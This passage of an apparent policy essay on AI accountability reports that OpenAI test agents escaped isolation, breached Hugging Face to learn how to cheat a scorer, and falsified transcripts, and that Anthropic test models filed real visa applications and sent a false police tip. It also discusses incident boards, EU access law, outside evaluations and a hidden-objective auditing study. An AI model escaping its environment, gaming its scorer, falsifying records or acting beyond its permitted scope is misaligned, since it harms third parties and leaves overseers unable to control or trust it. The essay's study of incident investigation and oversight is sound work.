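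CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026) reports that the vast majority of claims over the two crashes have settled on undisclosed terms. Juries in Chicago set the damages for a few families who did not settle. One jury awarded $49.5 million in May 2026 to the family of Samya Stumo, who was 24. In August, another awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, an engineer with the UN World Food Programme.

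Ryan's widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, had turned down settlement offers because she wanted accountability from a jury (Corry, 2026, *Chicago jury awards $29 million to family of Irish UN worker*). She heard Boeing admit full responsibility in a public courtroom (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). But Boeing could admit responsibility without explaining which decision was unreasonable or what it should have built instead. Once a defendant has conceded liability, even a plaintiff who refuses every settlement cannot force a trial about the design, unless a claim for punitive damages keeps the company's conduct in issue.

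The criminal case did not produce a ruling on the design either. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) recounts the case's history. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed the same day to postpone prosecution, and Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts in the charge. In May 2024 the department said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper compliance programme. A year later it made a new deal with Boeing and asked the court to dismiss the charge. Fortune (2025) reports that the new deal requires Boeing to spend $1.1 billion on fines, compensation and safety, and lets it choose its own compliance consultant.

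Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to reject it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge in March 2026, and *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that it refused to reconsider in May. In one sentence, the March opinion attributes both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with changes to MCAS. It omits the system's reliance on a single sensor, which the House staff treated as a central error. The judges were deciding what rights the families had in the prosecution and did not need to examine the design, so the sentence should not be read as a finding about it.

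Prosecutors brought one person to criminal trial, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737, whom they accused of deceiving the FAA about MCAS. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the stronger version of MCAS, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. The trial was about what one employee knew, which may reveal little about whether the company was careful, since even its chief project engineer missed basic facts.

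Strong evidence against a company can therefore make a court ruling less likely. Toyota, Tesla and Meta went to trial on liability because they thought they could win, and the plaintiffs had to prove their case about the design in public. Boeing had little to gain from defending MCAS before a jury. If the families suing OpenAI find an equally damaging test result, OpenAI might also settle or concede liability, and other developers would learn the details only if a judge, regulator or legislature published them.

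A dispute between companies could still bring more of Boeing's records into court. Subsidiaries of the airline Norwegian say that Boeing misled them into buying the MAX by overstating its safety. Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case* reports that they have asked a federal judge in Washington state to make a former executive testify about what Boeing's leaders knew during the plane's development. Even if they win, the verdict may cover only what Boeing told a customer and leave open whether it should have used the second sensor.

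## The Hugging Face breach and proposals for an AI incident board

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The United States has no accident board for AI, so OpenAI ran the main inquiry itself and chose the outsiders who examined part of it. The outsiders learned a lot about what the agents did, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded most of the questions a court would ask about OpenAI's design choices.

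### Who investigated and what they saw

According to The Decoder, OpenAI realised that its models were responsible at least a week after they first misbehaved, and by then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company then hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. OpenAI also brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour.

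Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

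The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. They recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks but went ahead.

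OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of an intrusion. After they asked how it had chosen the transcripts, OpenAI invited them back and eventually supplied about 1,300. The investigators estimated that the larger set covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the agents' main communication channel, and they revised their report substantially. OpenAI deserves credit for agreeing to share more transcripts, but it could have refused.

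Some limits remained:

- The investigators could not run the main model involved, an internal prototype, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it.
- They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out that agents had deleted something.
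- Many transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It missed data and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their judgement calls while drafting and editing. They stand by their findings, but investigators who hope to be invited again have a reason to soften their criticism.

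### What only OpenAI could answer

To decide whether OpenAI had been careless, a court would need to know more than what the agents did.

| Question for a negligence claim | Who examined it |
|---|---|
| What did the agents do, and what reasons did they give? | OpenAI, METR and Redwood |
| Did OpenAI have earlier warnings? | OpenAI |
| Did training encourage the behaviour? | OpenAI |
| Would existing safeguards have prevented it? | OpenAI |

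Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted there were earlier signs of trouble and gave evidence that training may have inadvertently contributed to the breach. But METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims. In September, The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) described outside security investigations that also traced the agents' activity to several weeks before the breach.

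One of OpenAI's findings bears on whether a safer design was available. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions. That is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but it also suggests that OpenAI had an effective precaution and tested the models without it. OpenAI could reply that the test was meant to measure what the models could do without such restraints. In that case, a better barrier between the test and the internet might have been the more useful precaution. An independent investigator would need to rerun the comparison and find out what a stronger barrier would have cost.

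### Why the law did not require an inquiry

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the breach arguably did not count. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, and it has three conditions:

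1. The model used deceptive techniques against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.
3. The way it did so showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The later finding about falsified transcripts strengthens the case that the first condition was met. It also seems arguable that the second was met, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills, not deception. The third is the hardest to meet, because the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and this breach hurt nobody physically. New York and Illinois define the term the same way.

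California officials said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the AI governance institute GovAI. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to give the state little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena point out that the law is circular because officials need the details of an incident to decide whether the company has to report it.

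OpenAI notified authorities in the European Union, where makers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents. But as GovAI notes, EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. The European Commission can ask for documents and evaluate a model itself, but it does not have to.

Law enforcement officials have stronger powers. CyberScoop reported in August that 15 state attorneys general had asked OpenAI for more details and that Alabama's had issued a subpoena. But attorneys general look for violations of the law, and they can keep what they find confidential or settle without publishing it.

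### Anthropic's disclosure

In October 2026, Anthropic published its own account of unintended actions by models it was testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic did not detect the tip until late September and told the police in early October.

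Anthropic volunteered these facts, some of them embarrassing, but outsiders still rely on the company to say how thoroughly it searched its logs and whether an engineer had earlier proposed blocking test models from live websites. The delay over the Philadelphia tip also matters for any future board, because routine deletion could erase the logs before anyone asks for them.

Soon after the disclosure, a White House task force said that developers must report incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, and near misses, even if nobody outside the company is affected. This description fits the Hugging Face breach much better than SB 53's definition does. The guidance also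 asks developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and look for root causes.

### How the NTSB investigated Uber's test car

The NTSB has already investigated one fatal failure of a machine-learning system. On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The board's report of November 2019 sets out how the car failed to stop:

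1. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact.
2. Uber had not designed the software to consider people crossing away from a crosswalk, so it never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle".
3. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using its record of her earlier movements. It therefore failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.
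4. About 1.2 seconds before the impact, it recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had built in a one-second delay before hard braking, to stop false alarms from causing dangerous stops, so the car waited.
5. After the delay it was too late to avoid her. In that situation Uber's design called for an alarm and gradual slowing, not full braking.

The car hit her at 39 mph. The operator, whose job was to take over if the software made a mistake, had been watching a television programme on her phone.

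Hard braking at step 4 would not have prevented the collision, but it might have made it survivable. The car was travelling at about 43 mph, or 19 metres per second, and Herzberg was about 22 metres away. With immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared, the impact speed would have been

√(19² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 7 metres per second,

or roughly 16 mph.

The investigators also had evidence of safer designs. Uber had turned off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions. Uber reran the crash with revised software, which began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Both companies had a stake in the results, but the tests gave anyone assessing the design a specific comparison to start from.

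Uber took part in the inquiry as a party, supplying the car's recorded data and engineers who could explain it. The NTSB could have issued a subpoena if Uber had refused. The board had 20 months to check the evidence, while METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, so no court ruled on the design. Without the board's report, the public might never have learned about the one-second delay.

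The Uber crash is only partly comparable to the Hugging Face breach. People at Uber had deliberately chosen the delay and the rule about old movements, so investigators could identify those choices much as Barr found gaps in Toyota's code. The NTSB did not have to explain why the trained part of the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg. Investigators of the Hugging Face breach would have the much harder task of explaining why training produced agents that pursued a forbidden goal so persistently.

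### When a company breaks the rules

Five days after Herzberg died, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Tesla joined the NTSB investigation as a party, then published details of the crash and blamed Huang before the investigation had finished. The NTSB removed Tesla as a party in April 2018, though Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw.

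The board could still demand Tesla's records, and it finished its report in February 2020. It found that Autopilot had steered the car towards the barrier and that Huang was probably distracted by a game on his phone. METR and Redwood had no power to demand OpenAI's records. If they had fallen out with OpenAI after their first visit, they would have had to base their report on the 285 transcripts.

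### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The federal government has also tried a weaker kind of board for computer security. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, with members from government agencies and private companies. It had no subpoena power and relied on companies to cooperate.

The board could still criticise a company bluntly. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's systems and read the email of senior US officials. In its April 2024 report, the board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published a theory of how the hackers got in, later realised it had no evidence for part of that theory, and corrected the public account only after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft was probably more willing to answer because it sells a lot of software to the government,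 and a developer with fewer government contracts might have been less willing.

The rest of the board's history shows how easily the government can steer or stop such a body. Biden ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers had reached government networks through a supplier's software, but it reviewed a different problem instead. The board had completed three reviews and was studying a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies when the new administration dismissed all its members in January 2025.

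### Proposals for an AI board

In March 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. The Hugging Face breach revived the idea. On 8 September 2026, *'Urgency Is Real'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that experts had called for a new federal investigative agency, arguing that "luck is no substitute for the law". Later that month, Senator Ed Markey proposed a board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies like OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In November, after a run of technology outages, members of both parties backed a combined board for cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

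GovAI's brief concentrates on the duties that would make an investigation possible. Its seven recommendations are to:

1. require companies to report near misses
2. cover incidents during training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. make it easier to trace an agent's actions to their source
5. specify which data developers must preserve
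6. try out safe harbours, meaning legal protection for companies that report early and candidly
7. make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

The second and third would have made the most difference to the Hugging Face inquiry, because the breach happened during an internal test. Better tracing might also have shortened the week in which nobody knew whose agents were responsible.

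The table compares these recommendations with the two existing models that a new board would be most likely to copy.

| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | GovAI's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Five presidential appointees, at most three from one party | Officials and private specialists | Independent investigators |
| Power to get evidence | Subpoena | Voluntary cooperation | Mandatory reports and investigations |
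| Data preservation | Can take custody of wreckage and recorders | None | Rules on what developers must keep |
| Publication | Final report and a public file of evidence | Public reports | Lessons shared across the industry |
| Use in court | Conclusions barred, facts allowed | No special rule | Safe harbours for candid reports |

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board with no power to investigate. The board would develop tests and best practices, and companies would report incidents voluntarily. Its members would be officials and outside experts, including some from AI companies, and they would have to disclose their financial ties and stand aside when they or their employers could benefit. The bill would also make developers give the National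 Security Agency access to advanced models, including their weights, 21 days before release. OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the breach, so that rule would not have applied to that model.

Data preservation probably matters more for AI than for aircraft, because an AI incident leaves no wreckage. The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers keep forensic records, including model weights (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). With the weights and the original test setup, a board could rerun the test without the impossible tasks, or with ChatGPT's standing instructions added. METR and Redwood could not do this with the main model. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) similarly proposes giving government investigators extensive access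 to run a model, some access to its inner workings, and the relevant documents.

### Objections to a board

Holding copies of advanced models would make a board an obvious target for spies, so its staff could instead work at the developer's offices, as METR and Redwood did, with the legal right to choose the tests and copy the results. The board could publish which safeguard failed but leave out exactly how the agents escaped, since those details could help someone repeat the attack. Warner's bill would let his board meet in private to discuss trade secrets and security flaws. Companies would probably overuse such an exemption, so the board, not the company, should decide what to withhold.

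Finding staff would be harder, because AI companies pay specialists far more than a government agency can. An AI board could borrow engineers from the developer, as the NTSB does from manufacturers under its party system, but it would then depend on the company much as the FAA depended on Boeing. A small permanent staff, plus specialists borrowed from universities and other developers, might be enough if conflict-of-interest rules kept rivals from seeing one another's secrets.

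The staff would also need AI tools that the company under investigation does not control. Usage restrictions on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, so it ran an openly available model on its own computers, according to The Record. OpenAI had to lift similar restrictions for METR and Redwood. A board could check important findings with models from at least two developers and have people read a random sample of the transcripts.

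Political control is the objection best supported by recent experience. The Cyber Safety Review Board existed by executive order, so a single administration could dismiss it immediately. Congress could give an AI board fixed terms and seats for both parties, as it did for the NTSB. Even those protections are less secure than they once seemed, because President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term ended. Requiring the board to publish the evidence by a set date would help, because a new administration could still replace the members but would find it harder to suppress a nearly finished inquiry.

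Companies might also stop writing things down or reporting problems. Hoefer points out that a claimant or prosecutor could learn from a candid incident report what failed and what engineers knew at the time. METR and Redwood also worried about discouraging disclosure. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for aviation since 1976 that partly addresses this problem. Pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could protect prompt reports of near misses while leaving the underlying logs and test results open to discovery. For serious incidents, a legal duty to report, with penalties for hiding them, is more reliable than voluntary reporting.

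An AI board should publish its measurements, the relevant transcripts and the results of any reruns for courts to use, even if Congress keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits, as it does with the NTSB's. Someone harmed by an unreleased model may have no other way to learn how it behaves, whereas someone injured by a car can hire an engineer to inspect the car.

White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that some members at a hearing on 2 December suggested current law may be adequate without new rules. Laws against hacking and deceptive business practices let officials punish a company, but they don't require anyone to work out why a model misbehaved or to tell other developers how to prevent it.

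Congress may investigate before it creates a board. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes their plans to oversee AI companies, including Markey's promise of large numbers of subpoenas. Like the House inquiry into Boeing, an investigation of OpenAI could obtain documents that specialist investigators never saw. The investigating committee should publish the underlying test records as well as its conclusions.

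## Access for researchers, evaluators and regulators without a lawsuit

Lawsuits and accident inquiries usually give outsiders access to a developer's files only after something has gone wrong. Outsiders can sometimes examine a design earlier, if a law compels access or the company agrees to it. The European Union has given approved researchers a way to obtain large platforms' internal data since October 2025, and has been able to demand AI developers' records since August 2026. In the United States, access still depends mostly on the companies' consent.

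### Asking a platform for its data

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online services. Article 40 covers platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Researchers' access to data*, a guide from Romania's regulator, ANCOM, explains that researchers, including those at non-profit bodies, can study these services' public data. Vetted researchers, who are approved by an EU authority, can also get data that is not public.

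The Commission's detailed rules of July 2025, called the delegated act, give examples of that data, including what individual users saw, how a platform personalises its recommendations, and the results of pre-launch tests of new features. A vetted researcher could ask Meta for the results of any experiment comparing a feed that stops with one that scrolls forever. Those results would have helped the jury in K.G.M.'s trial. The research must concern a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to children or elections, rather than one person's injury.

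An application works like this:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, describing the project, its funding, the data it needs and how the team will protect them. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and promise to publish their results free of charge.
2. The application goes to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that enforces the DSA, in either the researcher's country or the platform's. The coordinator where the platform is based always makes the decision, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a Commission research body. For most of the largest platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
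3. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets out the data and the method of access.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or its trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the coordinator has another 15 days to decide.

Platforms based in Ireland can also try mediation or appeal to the Irish courts, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' guides. The coordinator can withdraw access if the researcher breaks the terms.

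The delegated act created the portal, the mediation procedure and a deadline of about 80 working days for the coordinator's decision. It also requires platforms to publish catalogues of the data they hold, which helps researchers learn what they can request. Claimants often don't know which files exist to ask for. Platforms may suggest how researchers should get access, for example on a secure computer, but the European Commission said that these suggestions do not bind the coordinator.

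### The first refusals and fines

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their failed application for data from TikTok. They wanted to study paid political content on the platform around Romania's 2024 presidential election, and the data they asked for included reported posts and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. They applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. On 19 February 2026, the Irish coordinator turned them down on five of seven points.

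Some of these problems were paperwork. Goanta and Iamnitchi both worked full time at universities but had not proved it, because their documents were in a language the Irish authority does not use. They had also said too little about their independence, security, reasons for wanting each type of data, and what they would publish. They had helped test the procedure before it started, so most applicants would probably have done worse. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start, which favours large institutions.

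Progress after that was slow. In May 2026, nearly seven months after the portal opened, the Commission and several coordinators met the platforms to "facilitate the launch of the first requests", according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Studies based on the data will take longer.

The Commission has been quicker to act over public data, where it does not have to wait for an application. In October 2025 it told Meta and TikTok that their procedures for researchers appeared to break the law. In December it issued the first fine under the DSA, charging X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers.

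The DSA only partly covers AI chatbots. It can apply to a chatbot built into a designated platform, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over its chatbot, Grok. A separate chatbot is harder to classify, because the DSA defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' posts to the public. Its search function might still count as a search engine. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold for designation. But a designation limited to search would probably leave out the long private conversations at issue in the San Francisco lawsuits.

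### What the EU can demand from AI developers

The AI Act gives the Commission stronger powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Their makers must keep technical documentation that covers how they trained the model, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise. If a model is advanced enough to pose systemic risks, the maker must also include its evaluation results. This documentation contains much of what a court needs to judge a design. For example, a truthful account of what OpenAI designed a model to optimise should mention any reward for users' thumbs-up ratings.

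The Commission's AI Office can demand these documents and further information. If they are not enough to judge whether the maker complied, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It may ask for access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

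A scientific panel of up to 60 specialists, who must be independent of AI developers, advises the Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can issue a "qualified alert", which gives the Commission grounds to evaluate the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information its members need. The experts are in place before a dispute begins, which avoids the long search for neutral scientists that delayed the breast implant panel.

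These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the AI Office opened one channel for complaints and another for whistleblowers inside AI companies, and will keep what they send confidential. The whistleblower channel may be especially useful because an employee can tell the Office which test results to ask for. The FAA never asked Boeing for the 2012 simulator result because it did not know the result existed.

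The powers have limits. Makers of models that were on sale before August 2025, such as GPT-4o, have until August 2027 to comply. It is unclear how far the Act covers a prototype that a developer uses only internally, like the main model in the Hugging Face breach. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so an injured person could not simply ask it for a copy of the documentation. But the developer also keeps a copy, which a court applying the new Product Liability Directive could order it to disclose.

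### What METR saw at Anthropic

Much of what the public knows about developers' internal records comes from access that developers granted voluntarily. METR, a non-profit that also helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It was not judging whether a product was safe, but the terms and results of its work show how much outsiders can learn with a company's permission.

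METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw: measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

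METR mainly concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. One index of test scores showed Anthropic's progress at 1.9 times its earlier rate, but the same calculation for all developers' models gave 1.4.

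Outsiders deciding which figure to trust can't see much of the evidence they would need. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said this was to avoid helping other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence they can't see. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. A court deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care might have found that check more useful than the estimate of speed.

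METR's access exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. A reader could easily have taken the public statement to mean well short of two, though it was not exactly false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

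A British parliamentary committee has since tried to see the full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the report, but not a reason to withhold it from the committee. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is stronger, because courts routinely let experts read trade secrets under protective orders, as they did with Toyota's source code and OpenAI's chat logs, and a committee could accept similar restrictions.

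### Auditors chosen by the companies

On 29 September 2026 several AI companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators. By then METR's staff had been working at Anthropic for about seven weeks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company was giving METR "employee-like access". It also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

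The consulting firm Accenture fits Anthropic's definition of independence less well. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to test its models and safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That is about $200 million a year, under 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, so the fee alone would not make Accenture dependent. But Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, and a bad finding could unsettle Accenture's own customers. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better but that neither was available yet. As of September 2026, there were also no standards for what evaluators working inside a company may see or must report.

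A government tester does not need the company's money, but it may face political pressure. The US Commerce Department has its own testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reports that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. These requests do not show that anyone altered a test result, but a developer in dispute with the administration, or a claimant suing one of the administration's allies, would have reason to ask who saw the results before publication.

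### What each level of access can establish

Access can range from an ordinary user account to a desk inside the company. For judging a design, the kind of access matters more than the number of days an evaluator has it.

| What the outsider gets | What it can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | That a failure occurs, and how often in the outsider's own tests | Its cause, and its frequency in real use |
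| The model's written reasoning | Whether the model noted a rule before breaking it, or remarked that it was in a test | Whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer |
| Internal states, the patterns of activity inside the network | Whether a pattern linked to flattery or to recognising a test was active | What the pattern means, since researchers can misread it |
| Weights | Whether removing a safeguard, or retraining part of the model, changes the failure | Whether the developer could have known this at launch |
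| Training records | Which choices the developer made, and what it knew | Anything nobody wrote down |

A developer can let outsiders measure a model's internal states through a controlled interface without giving them the weights, which reduces the risk of theft. These measurements can help evaluators assess models that behave better when they recognise a test. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to that recognition in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. An evaluator who saw only the model's answers could have missed this effect.

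*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared levels of access more directly. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known quirks in the scoring programs that developers use in training. One was a supposed tendency to give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and the model learned to add chocolate even where it did not belong. Four teams who did not know about the training then had three days to find out what was wrong. The three teams with the weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only question the model and failed to find it.

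The result matters for the claim that OpenAI's training rewarded flattery, because the planted fault was similar. But only one team worked without the weights and data, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. The study also can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, since no team had just one of them. And the three successful teams knew there was a fault to find, which an expert examining a commercial model would not.

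Most outside evaluations before release give testers far less. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days with the model and its visible reasoning. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the summary. This is a reasonable way to get a quick second opinion on a model's abilities, but a court should give it little weight as evidence of a safe design because the developer supplied most of the information. NASA's figure for the Camry's memory use was unreliable for the same reason, since it came from Toyota.

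### Protecting researchers who test without permission

A researcher can use an ordinary account without negotiating access, but must follow the company's terms of use. Testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm means trying to provoke answers that those terms may forbid, so the company could close the account. In 2021 Facebook similarly disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political adverts with volunteers' help, saying that they had broken its privacy rules.

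*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow rules for reporting what they find. Developers would also promise not to suspend those people's accounts, perhaps with an independent body deciding who qualifies. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and a test for sycophancy may not count as security research.

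Developers can fairly object that someone trying to extract weapon instructions could claim to be a researcher. Requiring researchers to register in advance would deal with most such cases, and a company could still block the most dangerous requests. Protection should also cover researchers who testify. Otherwise a developer could close an expert's account after the first deposition and then argue at trial that the expert had not tested the latest version.

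### Whether evaluators can become independent experts

Courts need people who understand how developers train models but do not work for one. Some outsiders are gaining that knowledge because developers voluntarily give them access. METR's staff, for example, have read internal training measurements that very few outsiders have seen. METR is funded by donations and raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*, so no single developer could ruin it by cancelling a contract.

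METR has also criticised its hosts. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research in May 2026 and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and badly framed. Expert witnesses do very similar work when they assess whether a company's tests justify its conclusions. METR's president gave written testimony to the US Senate in September.

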